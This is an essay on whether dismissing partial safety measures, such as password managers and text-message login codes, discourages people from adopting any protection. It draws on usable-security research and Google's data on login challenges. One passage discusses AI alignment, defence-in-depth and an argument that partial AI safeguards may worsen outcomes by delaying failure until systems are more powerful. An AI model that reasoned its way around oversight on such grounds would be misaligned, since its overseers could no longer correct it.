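# When dismissing partial safety measures leads people to adopt none

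## The claim, and how a case can test it

A partial safety measure prevents some of a harm and leaves the rest. Most everyday precautions are partial, and many have critics who point to the remaining harm and call for a full measure, a stronger step that would deal with the whole problem, whether or not it exists yet. Password managers, which create and store a different password for every account, met such critics after a Google researcher found a serious flaw in LastPass, a popular one. Some people concluded that nobody should use a password manager at all. In *Password managers don't have to be perfect*, Troy Hunt asked what those people would use instead. Mostly they would rely on memory, and because people can remember only a few random strings, they would repeat one weak password everywhere. Hunt even defended the paper password book that security experts like to mock. Only people with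 physical access to the book can read it, and they are far fewer than the people who can try a guessed password online.

The complaint against such critics is that they cause some people to adopt no safety measure. A critic says that a measure does not solve the problem, and some of the audience hear that it is worthless and drop out, either by giving up the measure or by never starting it. Critics presumably hope that people will instead upgrade to a stronger measure. Many people will do neither, because they never heard the criticism or did not care.

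Professional advisers who give the public technical advice tend to believe that dismissing partial measures leads people to adopt none. Ask Leo's *The Nirvana Fallacy* blames the fear of intercepted text messages for people's refusal to use any two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A columnist for the trade publication Dark Reading admits to having mocked password books and now thinks that over-strict advice makes people give up. Both could be right, but neither offers data. People also skip precautions because they take effort, and an adviser who hears only their excuse cannot easily tell whether it is the real reason.

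### Dismissing a measure and stating its limits

Dismissal here means criticism that rejects a partial measure because it does not solve the whole problem. A critic who reports a flaw in a password manager and tells users to install the update is stating a limit, but one who cites the same flaw to tell users to stop using password managers is dismissing the measure.

Harold Demsetz described the mistake in the second sentence in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He complained that economists judged real institutions against an ideal, found a gap, and concluded that the real ones were inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach", though most economists now say "nirvana fallacy", according to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023). Demsetz preferred a "comparative institution approach", which compares the real options with one another. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow,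 who had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore finance it. Demsetz replied that examining private firms alone cannot establish this. The Fraser Institute compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second without watching them skate.

Demsetz found three errors in this way of thinking, all of which appear in arguments about safety. The first is to assume that the untried alternative is better. The second is to forget that closing the gap takes resources. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. The third is to wish that people were different, as when a security expert recommends a tool that only other security experts will put up with.

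In the passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints, Demsetz allows an ideal to serve as a yardstick, provided the analyst compares every practical option with it and picks the one that comes closest. So a critic can measure how far a safety step falls short of an ideal, or compare it with a stronger step that people can actually get, without committing a fallacy. Fallacious criticism also isn't always harmful, and correct criticism can still scare people away from something useful.

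There is a little evidence that an honest statement of a measure's limits need not scare people away from it. *False Sense of Security* (Sandman, 2018), a column by a risk-communication consultant, describes informal focus groups with hotel staff in Malaysia. Some groups heard enthusiastic praise of hand-washing as a defence against bird flu. Others heard that it was not all that great but was the best defence available, and they planned to wash their hands more than the first groups did. The participants were few and were guessing at their own future behaviour, and Sandman does not present the result as proof.

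### What the critics have on their side

A partial measure can itself do harm. The most common objection is that it gives false assurance, so people trust it to do more than it can and take more risks. Sandman thinks this matters most when a hazard is serious and every available precaution is weak, because people then need several precautions and may stop at one. The column cites a 2017 study of healthcare workers with flu-like illness, in which 45% of the vaccinated went to work sick, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. Perhaps the vaccinated workers assumed they only had a cold.

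Computer security has similar findings. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of paid antivirus programs were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after correcting for the possibility that people buy antivirus because they were attacked, but it shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. The data are self-reported, and Jardine treats the study as a preliminary test. Pearman, Munson and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, observed more than 200 home users and surveyed 249. They found hints of the same pattern but called for larger samples.

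Researchers have studied face masks much more, with conflicting results. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against false assurance. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in 5 of 6 field experiments.

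Warning that a precaution gives false assurance can itself be a way of dismissing it. The World Health Organization gave this warning about masks early in the pandemic, and *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* notes that such worries may have delayed protective measures. Sandman, who collected examples for decades, observes that experts make this criticism almost only of precautions they already dislike. Flu experts warn that masks give the public a false sense of security, but they don't repeat the warning when many hospitals require masks for staff who refuse the flu vaccine.

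Critics also fear displacement, in which a partial measure reduces support or effort for the full one. Sandman's example is again flu vaccine, which is usually less than 50% effective. In 2012 Michael Osterholm and colleagues at the University of Minnesota argued that health officials had oversold it, and that companies therefore saw little reason to invest in a vaccine against many strains. Officials have since become franker and research funding has risen a little, though Sandman cannot show that one led to the other. A partial measure can also increase effort, since people who take one precaution often take more because they now think of themselves as people who take the risk seriously. Experiments can test which effect is stronger, and researchers have run some on support for regulation.

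Attackers, unlike flu viruses, can study a defence and change their methods to get around it. A filter that stops 80% of today's attacks may stop almost none next year if attackers can find the kinds that get through and all switch to those. Such a filter may therefore be nearly useless against a determined opponent, in which case people who give it up lose very little. But it may keep stopping 80% of attacks for years if they come from opportunists who try the same trick on everyone.

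Some philosophers have taken the case against partial measures furthest in AI, and their argument uses a few terms that need defining. Developers train an AI model such as a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training moves the model towards answers that people rate highly. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to achieve this.

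The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten techniques that all fail in the same circumstances protect no better than one. A mediocre technique that fails independently of the others can be worth more than a good one that fails alongside them, so nobody can judge a partial measure in AI entirely on its own.

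In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling, so the kind thing is to refuse it. They then apply the same reasoning to an AI system. Safety measures make the outcome worse, they argue, if a failure is bound to come, if a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and if the measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful.

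Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies by the premise that each rejects. Optimists deny that failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators expect failure and want to limit the harm it does. Holists look beyond the first failure, for instance to what people would learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer the optimists that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, and that even if safety keeps pace with danger there will be bad moments, one of which may be enough to cause failure. They do not extend the argument to door locks or sterile scalpels, because locking a door does not make burglars more powerful.

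The argument by Cappelen and colleagues depends on whether withholding a partial safety measure would hold developers back, as refusing a climber chalk might keep the climber low. One reader of the paper remarked on a web forum that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method, and if so, withholding one would not slow them down. Another objected that the paper overlooks a pause in development, which is what some safety advocates mainly ask for. Still, the argument describes a real possibility, including in cases well short of catastrophe. A safeguard just good enough to get a dangerous product approved can leave people worse off than no safeguard would.

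### When criticism does more good than harm

A rough calculation shows how much upgrading it takes to make up for people who drop out. The arithmetic is original, and deliberately crude. Suppose that everyone in an audience uses a partial measure that blocks a share p of the harm they would suffer with no protection, and that a better measure blocks a larger share, q. A critic speaks. A share u of the audience upgrades, a share d drops out, and the rest carry on as before. Each person who upgrades avoids an extra q − p of harm, and each person who drops out takes on p. Criticism therefore reduces harm only when

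u(q − p) > d × p

If a partial measure blocks 80% of the harm and a better one blocks 95%, each person who upgrades gains 15 percentage points of protection and each person who drops out loses 80. A critic of the partial measure therefore needs more than 5.3 upgrades for every dropout to do more good than harm. If 60 people in a thousand upgrade and 10 drop out, the critic does slightly more good than harm, but with only 50 upgrades the critic does net harm. If the partial measure blocks only 20%, one upgrade makes up for almost four dropouts, so criticizing a weak measure can do net good even if a good part of the audience drops out.

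Public health researchers have made similar calculations. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* (Lund and Vedoy, 2019) cites a modelling study of snus, a smokeless tobacco that expert committees typically rate at less than a tenth as harmful as smoking. In that study, 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one smoker who switches to it.

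The rule omits some things that affect whether criticism does good. If no better measure exists, nobody can upgrade and every dropout is a loss. The criticism may prompt someone to invent a better measure, but that may take years, and the rule doesn't count it. People also differ in how much they have to lose, so a critic who persuades the few at greatest risk may do more good than a head count would indicate. And when the audience is a company or a standards body, one decision can change what every user does.

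False assurance makes a partial measure worse than nothing only if people take on enough extra danger to outweigh its protection. Suppose the measure blocks a fraction p of the harm, and people who trust it increase their exposure by a fraction r. Their harm is then (1 + r)(1 − p) times what it would be with no measure and no extra risk. This is greater than 1 only when r is greater than p/(1 − p). Exposure would have to more than double for a measure that blocks half the harm, and rise to more than five times its old level for one that blocks 80%.

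| Harm the partial measure blocks | Upgrades needed per dropout, if the better measure blocks 95% | Rise in exposure that cancels the partial measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 25% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 100% |
| 80% | 5.3 | 400% |
| 90% | 18 | 900% |

Measured changes in behaviour are often small beside these figures. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home once they were under a mask order. For someone who spent four hours a day out, 24 more minutes is a 10% increase, which would cancel a measure that blocks less than about 9% of the harm. Time away from home is a poor measure of exposure, though, since some of the extra visits were to restaurants, and Yan and colleagues leave open whether transmission rose or fell.

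### Four questions for each case

A case in which critics dismissed a partial measure can test the causal claim if the record answers four questions:

1. Was the technical criticism true?
2. Could the same people get something better at a cost they could bear?
3. Did the partial measure lead people to take more risk, or displace the full one?
4. Did adoption fall or stall, and was criticism the cause, rather than cost, commercial interest or indifference?

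The last question is the hardest to answer, because a measure that critics attack is often also a nuisance to use or a threat to somebody's business. Timing helps, since if criticism drove people away, adoption should change course only after the criticism. The reasons people give also help, though people repeat reasons they have picked up elsewhere, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether the belief or the behaviour came first. Lund and Vedoy found that Norwegians who thought snus very harmful were less likely to have used it in their last attempt to stop smoking, but the survey asked about both in the same interview. A comparison with similar people who did not hear the criticism, or with a similar measure that critics left alone, is better evidence than either timing or stated reasons.

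A British study of statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart attack and stroke, examined timing and included a comparison. In October 2013 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published two articles that readers saw as critical of statins, and press coverage of side effects peaked the following March. In *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (2016), Matthews, Herrett and colleagues tracked monthly prescriptions from 2011 to 2015 in a database covering about 7% of the UK population. After the coverage, patients' odds of stopping statins were higher than the earlier trend predicted, by 11% among those who had never had heart or artery disease and by 12% among those who had. Prescriptions for glaucoma, another condition that calls for lifelong preventive treatment, showed no such change. The researchers also found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the coverage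 had come a year earlier. They estimated that about 219,000 extra people across the UK stopped taking statins within six months, after which the rate of stopping returned to normal.

The articles had focused on people at low risk, but patients who had already had a heart attack or stroke also stopped taking statins. That fits the middle link of the chain, where an audience hears a broader message than the critic sent. But the statin critics were warning of side effects, not arguing that the drug leaves most of the problem unsolved. Matthews and colleagues also say that their design cannot confirm a cause, and something else that affected only statins might have happened in the same months.

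People who never start are harder to count than people who stop. Among patients whose doctors had recorded a high risk of heart disease, the share who began taking statins did not fall. But the odds that a patient had any recorded risk score fell by 15%. Some patients may have refused to discuss their risk, or some doctors may have stopped raising it, and these patients would be missing from the figures for new prescriptions.

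## How people respond to security advice that asks for too much

When people give up a precaution that critics have attacked, the reason may simply be that it was too much trouble. Researchers in usable security, the study of how people understand, follow and reject security tools and advice, have mostly pursued this explanation. They find that people have little time and attention for security, and that experts ask for far more of both than people will give. A critic who tells people to replace an easy precaution with a hard one asks for even more.

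### When it makes sense to ignore advice

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argued that users were right to ignore security advice, though security experts often say they do so because they are lazy or don't understand the danger. Everyone who follows a piece of advice has to make an effort, often every day, but the advice helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

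Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and costs each victim 10 hours of clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is a loss of a tenth of an hour, or six minutes a year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take less than six minutes a year to follow, which leaves

10 hours ÷ (365 × 100) ≈ 0.98 seconds per user per day

Anything slower costs users more time than the attack does. More generally, if advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and an attack costs each victim H, the advice is worth following only when

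yearly cost of following it < Δp × H

Herley complains that experts ask only whether Δp is greater than zero, and almost any precaution passes that test.

His main example is phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real one to steal passwords. Experts first told people to distrust web addresses made up of numbers. Attackers switched to misspelled company names, and then to addresses with the correct name in the wrong place. The instructions grew each time, until users practically had to learn how a browser reads an address. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. At 10 hours per victim, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year. Someone who checks addresses for one minute a day spends 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Perfect protection would justify only 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley attaches that limit to advice that halves the risk, but by his own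 rule such advice would justify only half of it.)

The gap looks even stranger when measured in money. Herley valued the time of 180 million American adults at twice the minimum wage, so one minute a day from each of them was worth $15.9 billion a year. At the same rate, the time phishing victims spent dealing with the aftermath was worth about $96 million. He estimated that phishers stole $60 million, most of which banks seemed to refund.

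These figures are averages, and some people have far more to lose than 10 hours. The calculation also counts victims in a population that already takes some precautions, so it may understate what those precautions prevent. It is a much stronger argument against daily vigilance than against a precaution that people set up once. If a tool took half an hour to install, needed no further attention and stopped the 1% attack completely, it would save the average user that half hour in five years.

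Herley's case against password rules resembles the complaints of people who dismiss partial measures, but he also weighs the effort the rules require. He points out that a strong password does nothing against phishing or against a keylogger, which is software that records what a person types. Frequent password changes help only if a thief waits weeks before using a stolen password. He cites an estimate that a typical user had 25 accounts and used each password for about four of them, so obeying the rule against reuse would mean remembering almost four times as many passwords. He objects to a rule when it burdens users more than the harm it prevents would, which is the kind of comparison Demsetz wanted economists to make. He also says that much of the advice would help people who followed it, and that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies.

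Two of Herley's remarks come closer to the claim that criticism makes people give up. Experts had warned that a Windows computer without the latest updates would be infected within 12 minutes of going online, and he supposes that someone who hears this may wonder why they should take even basic precautions. He also warns that experts who exaggerate every danger teach people to ignore them. Both remarks are plausible, but he gives no data on how people reacted to such warnings.

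### Why the list of advice keeps growing

Herley observed in 2009 that whoever withdraws a piece of security advice bears all the downside and gets no benefit, which may explain why experts keep so much advice that takes more effort than it is worth. In *More is Not the Answer* (2014), he added that experts behave as if users had effort to spare. Two billion people who each spend five seconds a day typing passwords use 1,389 working years every day. Security also has to compete for attention with websites and advertisers whose income depends on that attention. Herley proposed that advice should be "effort-neutral", so that anyone who asks users to do more in one place must say where they can do less.

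Security advice sometimes asks users for effort that someone else should make. Thieves who steal a company's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it on their own computers, and experts responded by asking every user for a more complicated password. Herley thinks companies should protect the file better. Some of the users' effort was also wasted, because some password-strength meters rated "Pa$$w0rd" as very strong and "wpnfusg" as weak. Experts also lose credibility when they call a step essential and millions of people skip it without noticeable harm.

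Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that security advice accumulates because claims that something is insecure cannot be refuted. A break-in can show that a system is insecure, but nothing can show that it is secure, because a system that has survived so far may fail tomorrow. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and even that does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

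Suppose a rule says that passwords must have at least eight characters. To refute the claim that this rule is necessary for safety, someone would have to find a password that breaks the rule and will stay safe, but nobody can ever establish that a password will stay safe. One successful guess at a password that obeyed the rule is enough to refute the claim that the rule is sufficient. So evidence can show that the existing rules are not enough, but it can never show that one of them is unnecessary.

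Experts often make the milder claim that a measure improves security. Researchers can check this by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't. If they find no difference, defenders can reply that the measure is like a lifeboat, which helps only if the ship sinks, or that attackers may not have noticed the weakness yet. They can also reply that the attack is too rare for the study to detect an effect. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years. Herley would require experts to state the conditions under which a measure should visibly improve outcomes, so that their claims can be shown to be wrong.

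Without claims of that kind, nobody can rank the advice. Herley finds no evidence that could settle whether it matters more to avoid writing passwords down or to change them regularly. Together, the rules can even be impossible to follow. Using a different random password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would require a person to memorize 4,525 random bits, which is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

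The same logic applies to criticism of partial measures. No amount of successful use can disprove the claim that a measure is insecure, but a prediction that it will stop fewer than half of account thefts next year can be tested by counting the thefts.

### The compliance budget and security fatigue

Herley treats each piece of advice as a separate trade-off, but people also seem to have a limit on the total effort they will make. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the perceived drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues found that employees complied up to a threshold, after which compliance declined. They call this threshold the compliance budget and advise managers to manage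 it as carefully as a financial budget.

In *Comply or die is dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) later analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security policies. Employees saw a conflict between security and getting their work done. Their employers could set rules and punish violations, whereas home users can ignore an expert without penalty.

Once people have used up the budget, they can take on a new precaution only by giving up an old one. This complicates the calculation in the previous section, which compared how many people upgrade a single measure with how many abandon it. Someone who adopts a demanding full measure may neglect something unrelated, such as software updates, to make room for it. Researchers who tracked only the criticized measure would count that person as an upgrade and overlook the neglected updates.

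Some people become tired of security altogether. Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues described this "security fatigue" in a 2016 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More than half of the people they interviewed brought up tiredness in some form without being asked about it. One said of security warnings, "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore". According to NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, people who felt this way tended to avoid decisions, choose the easiest option or break the rules. The researchers recommended giving users fewer security decisions, making the right choice easy and keeping the choices consistent.

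Some participants also asked how they could protect their data when large organizations kept getting hacked. Dismissing partial measures might encourage similar reasoning, in which people hear that protection has failed somewhere and conclude that their own precautions are pointless. But these participants had heard about break-ins, not expert criticism of precautions they used. Others thought that nobody would bother to attack them, or that security was their bank's job, and either belief would discourage precautions even without such criticism.

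The team also conducted all 40 interviews well before the results were published, between January and March 2011, around Washington and in central Pennsylvania (McNeil, 2016, *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*). The researchers recorded what people said about their habits but did not follow them to see whether the tired ones took fewer precautions.

### Hundreds of good ideas in no particular order

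Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, found that most of the advice was reasonable. This may make the overload harder to fix than if most of it were bad. They asked 50 people what they would search for to learn about online security, and collected the top 20 Google results for each of 110 searches. They added pages from websites that security researchers, IT staff and librarians recommended. After removing irrelevant pages, they had 1,264 documents, of which 229 were advertisements and 421 contained nothing a reader could act on. The other 614 contained 374 distinct pieces of advice, and the US government alone offered 205 of them.

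Redmiles and colleagues then measured three kinds of quality. They tested whether people could understand the documents, partly by asking them to fill in missing words. For each piece of advice, three ordinary users rated how confident they were that they could follow it and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult following it would be. Three security professionals judged whether it would make a typical user safer, by how much, and how high they would rank it among their recommendations. In all, 1,586 users and 41 professionals took part.

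The professionals judged 89% of the advice effective. Users rated the 374 pieces of advice on four measures of how easy they were to follow, and gave only 49 the worst possible score on any measure. But those 49 included using a different password for every account and using a password manager, each of which the professionals thought would cut a user's risk by about half. The documents were more difficult than the advice in them, and readers on average understood them only partly or poorly.

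Neither group could narrow the list down. The professionals placed 118 pieces of advice in their "top five". They placed another 25 higher still, according to *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019), a dissertation that reports the same study in more detail. Users put 146 pieces in their top three. The two groups' rankings barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.175, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

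The study's design probably makes the professionals look more indecisive than they are. They saw random batches of ten pieces of advice, and nobody had to judge all 374 or choose a final five. Calling something a top-five precaution is easy when you don't see what it would displace. Still, people who write advice usually work in much the same way, adding one item at a time.

The professionals were also slow to drop old advice. NIST once recommended changing passwords frequently and now recommends changing them only after a breach. This is a partial exception to Herley's argument, since an influential body did withdraw a rule. But the new advice had not reached everyone. Three professionals judged the advice not to change a password unless it has been compromised, and all three called it harmful.

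All three professionals who judged writing passwords on paper called that harmful too. Hunt defends the practice, however, and Herley thinks a note kept in a wallet adds risk only from someone who can get at the wallet. One of the 374 pieces of advice was not to use a password manager, and the three professionals each judged it differently. So a reader looking for help online can find both advice to use a partial measure and advice to avoid it. Redmiles and colleagues did not test what people do when they see both.

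The researchers asked users whether they followed each piece of advice at least some of the time, and the dissertation compares the answers with the other ratings. A correlation of 0 would mean that a rating did not help predict whether people followed the advice.

| Rating of the advice | Correlation with how many users said they followed it |
|---|---|
| How high users ranked it | 0.600 |
| Users' confidence that they could do it | 0.391 |
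| How easy users thought it was | 0.367 |
| How little it would disrupt them | 0.355 |
| How little time it would take | 0.305 |
| How high professionals ranked it | 0.212 |

People were more likely to report following advice that seemed easy, as the research on burden would predict. But how important they thought the advice was predicted this better than any rating of effort. A critic who dismisses a precaution as useless is attacking its importance. If people take precautions because they believe in them, such criticism could discourage them from taking even easy ones.

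The correlation does not establish this. The same users rated the advice and reported whether they followed it, and people may call a precaution important because they already take it. They may also exaggerate how careful they are. In another part of the dissertation, Redmiles compared 2,092 survey responses about software updates with 517,932 records of actual updates. Survey respondents said they would install an update within a week, but most users in the records took a few weeks.

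### What an experiment on dismissal would need

Herley's rule gives a reason to expect criticism to affect behaviour. People weigh the effort of a precaution against the benefit they expect, and a critic can lower that expectation without changing the effort. Suppose an attack wastes six minutes of the average user's time a year, and a precaution against it takes four. Someone who thinks the precaution always works expects a net saving of two minutes and keeps using it. If a critic persuades them that it works only half the time, they expect it to save three minutes for four minutes of effort, so they stop, even if nothing better exists.

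If the precaution does work only half the time, this person has made a sensible, better-informed decision. An honest statement of limits can therefore reduce adoption too, and the drop need not be a mistake. Dismissal does harm when it makes people think a precaution is much weaker than it is. By the same reasoning, criticism should affect decisions most when a precaution is barely worth the trouble. It should have less effect on people who have already installed something that needs no further effort, so critics may deter more new users than they drive away existing ones.

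Researchers could test this by recruiting people who use a partial measure, or are about to start, and randomly assigning what they hear. Some would hear nothing about its weaknesses, some an accurate statement of its limits, and some a dismissal. Half of each group would also hear a recommendation of a stronger measure. This is necessary because critics often dismiss one measure while recommending a harder one, and people who then do nothing may have been put off by the difficulty of the harder one. Some weeks later, the researchers would need to check what people were actually using rather than ask them, since people overstate their diligence in surveys.

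No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on a computer security precaution. The earlier work that Redmiles and colleagues describe is mostly about ways to get people to do more, such as warnings that are harder to ignore and "nudges" towards safer choices. The studies of statin coverage and of hand-washing in Malaysia are closer to the question, but the first concerned side effects and the second measured only what people said they planned to do. For computer security, the evidence on dismissal has to come from real cases.

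## Text-message login codes

Many websites protect an account by texting a code to its owner. After the owner enters a password, the site sends the code, usually six digits long, and the owner enters that too. A thief who has only the password can't get in. Text codes are the most common form of two-factor authentication, and the phone is the second proof of identity. Security experts have been arguing about them for a decade. Google has measured how many attacks they stop, and Twitter later took them away from most of its users, so there is more evidence here than in most disputes of this kind.

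An attacker can get a code by taking over the victim's phone number, usually by persuading the phone company that the customer wants the number moved to a new SIM card. Jack Dorsey, who used to run Twitter, lost control of his own Twitter account this way in 2019, according to Graham Cluley's *As Twitter forces users to remove text message 2FA*. Text messages are also unencrypted, so an intruder in a phone company's network can read them. An attacker without access to the phone network can use a fake login page. The victim types in the password and then the code, and the attacker immediately enters both on the real page.

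Authenticator apps replace the text message with a code that the phone computes from a secret it shares with the website. But people can type that code into a fake page as easily as a texted one. Security keys and passkeys avoid text messages and also protect against fake pages. A security key is a small physical device, while a passkey uses a secret stored on the user's phone or laptop. Both tie the secret to the website's address, so a page at the wrong address gets nothing it can use. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a method counts as phishing-resistant only if it works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Such a method spares users the address-checking that Herley thought was not worth their time.

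### From "deprecated" to "restricted"

In July 2016 NIST published a draft of its rules on how federal agencies should check who is logging in. The draft described codes sent by SMS, the technical name for text messages, as "deprecated", and advised designers of new systems to consider alternatives. Fortune (2016) reported that NIST was poised to ban the codes for services that plug into government systems, and quoted the draft's warning that they "will no longer be allowed" in later versions. SecurityWeek quoted the same sentence with "may" instead of "will". (NIST was taking comments on the draft in public, so the wording may have changed between the two reports.)

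NIST issued an explanation within days, which CyberScoop attributes to the adviser Paul Grassi. Grassi translated "deprecated" as "you can use this puppy for now, but it's on its way out". NIST worried mainly about attacks that can be carried out remotely and in bulk. Stealing a phone takes time and travel, but researchers had shown that attackers could redirect or intercept text messages en masse. Grassi added that a text code on top of a password was less effective than some other methods "but more effective than a single factor".

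NIST had stated the limits of text codes, but much of its audience heard a dismissal, as may also have happened with the articles about statins. Schneier on Security's *NIST is No Longer Recommending Two-Factor Authentication Using SMS* (2016), a very short blog post, appeared the week after the explanation. Its title mentioned neither government systems nor the fact that agencies could keep using the codes for the time being. The simpler version was still circulating seven years later, when Cluley, who thinks text codes are better than nothing, wrote that NIST had stopped recommending them years earlier.

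By then NIST had softened its position. In its final rules of June 2017, it dropped the word "deprecated" and classed codes sent over the phone network as "restricted". NIST (2022) later spelled out that an agency could use them if it accepted the risk, told users about it, offered at least one unrestricted alternative and made a plan in case the codes became unacceptable. SAP, a software company with a commercial interest in text messaging, suggested that lobbying by the wireless industry's trade association and others had worked. It also complained that misleading headlines had damaged text codes, but offered no figures.

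The 2025 revision still classifies codes sent by text or voice call as restricted, the only method with that status. NIST considers them less secure than the alternatives but still necessary for some public government services. For services that need high confidence about who is logging in, NIST also requires a phishing-resistant option. Rules like these address the fear that text codes will displace stronger methods, since an agency can't offer only text codes for those services.

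US advice to people in senior government or political positions became much blunter in December 2024, after hackers linked to the Chinese government stole call records from phone companies and got into some people's private communications. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) told them not to use text codes as a second factor. It recommended security keys or passkeys, with authenticator apps for less valuable accounts. It also told them to switch text codes off after enrolling in something better, because an attacker could otherwise use the codes to get around the stronger method.

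CISA recommended a replacement for text-message codes, explained why, and said whom the advice was mainly for. At a briefing covered by Cybersecurity Dive, an official urged everyone else to read the guidance too and apply the parts "that suit their needs". Someone who sees only the instruction not to use text codes could still conclude that a password alone is no worse.

### How many attacks the codes stop

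The best measurements are in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019). When a login looks suspicious, for instance because it comes from a new country, Google challenges the person to prove who they are. It may text a code to a phone linked to the account, or show a prompt on the phone asking the owner to tap "Yes". If no suitable phone is linked to the account, Google uses other tests, such as a code sent to a backup email address or a question about the account.

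Doerfler and colleagues used records of accounts that attackers had targeted to study those attackers' attempts to log in to Google between February and May 2018. They found over 350,000 login challenges presented to hijackers. Automated programs received 300,000 of these, phishers who had stolen passwords in bulk received 50,867, and attackers who had singled out their victims received 453, across 214 accounts. The researchers checked 100 sessions by hand from each of the two larger groups, and all were real hijacking attempts. They counted an attack as stopped if the attacker failed the challenge or gave up on it.

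| Challenge | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | too few cases |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | too few cases |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% ± 2 | 68% ± 1 | 79% ± 26 |
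| Naming the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | too few cases |

The critics were right that text codes are weaker than the best alternatives, and the gap is widest for people who are targeted individually. Doerfler and colleagues think prompts do better partly because they show the type and location of the device trying to log in, which may alert the victim. A texted code doesn't include this information and may stay valid for hours or even days. Security keys stopped every attack in the data, including two targeted ones, though the numbers are very small. On a larger scale, Google gave keys to more than 85,000 of its own employees and reported in 2018 that none had been successfully phished since.

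By the break-even rule, though, criticism of text codes reduces harm only if many more people upgrade to prompts than give up text codes without replacing them. Against bulk phishing, each upgrade gains 3 percentage points of protection and each dropout loses 96, so breaking even takes 32 upgrades for every dropout. Within the margins of error, that number could be as low as 19 or as high as 97. Against targeted attacks, an upgrade gains 14 points and a dropout loses 76, so breaking even takes about 5.4 upgrades. Text codes already stop all automated attacks, so no number of upgrades can make up for a dropout there.

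The rule assumes that dropouts have no protection left. This is too pessimistic for Google, which would challenge them in some other way. If that other challenge stops a share b of attacks, a dropout loses only p − b. For example, if someone without a phone on the account must name a backup email address, that still stops 68% of bulk phishing attacks. That person loses 28 percentage points of protection instead of 96, and 9.3 upgrades would make up for the loss. If Google asks about the last login location instead, it would take nearly 29 upgrades. Many websites have no such system, and for their users the original figure of 32 is closer to the truth.

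These figures come from challenges to suspicious logins, not from accounts enrolled in two-factor authentication. People who enrol may be more careful than average or have more to lose, and attackers may treat their accounts differently. The sample also covers only the attackers Google knew about, and some automated programs may have been checking whether passwords worked rather than seriously trying to pass the challenge.

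Attackers have also changed their methods since 2018. Some now send prompts repeatedly until the victim approves one to make them stop. NIST's 2025 rules no longer accept prompts that a user can approve just by pressing "Yes", and require the user to transfer a code between the two devices. The rules still allow text codes, with restrictions, although Google's prompts outperformed them by a clear margin in 2018.

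### Whether critics kept adoption low

Some people in the security industry blamed their colleagues for how few people used any second factor. In The Outline's *Two passwords are always better than one*, the security educator Jessy Irwin describes teaching an Uber driver to use two-factor authentication while they sat in traffic. When Irwin posted about it on Twitter, some people called the method "security theater", said it was less secure than a password alone, or accused Irwin of malpractice.

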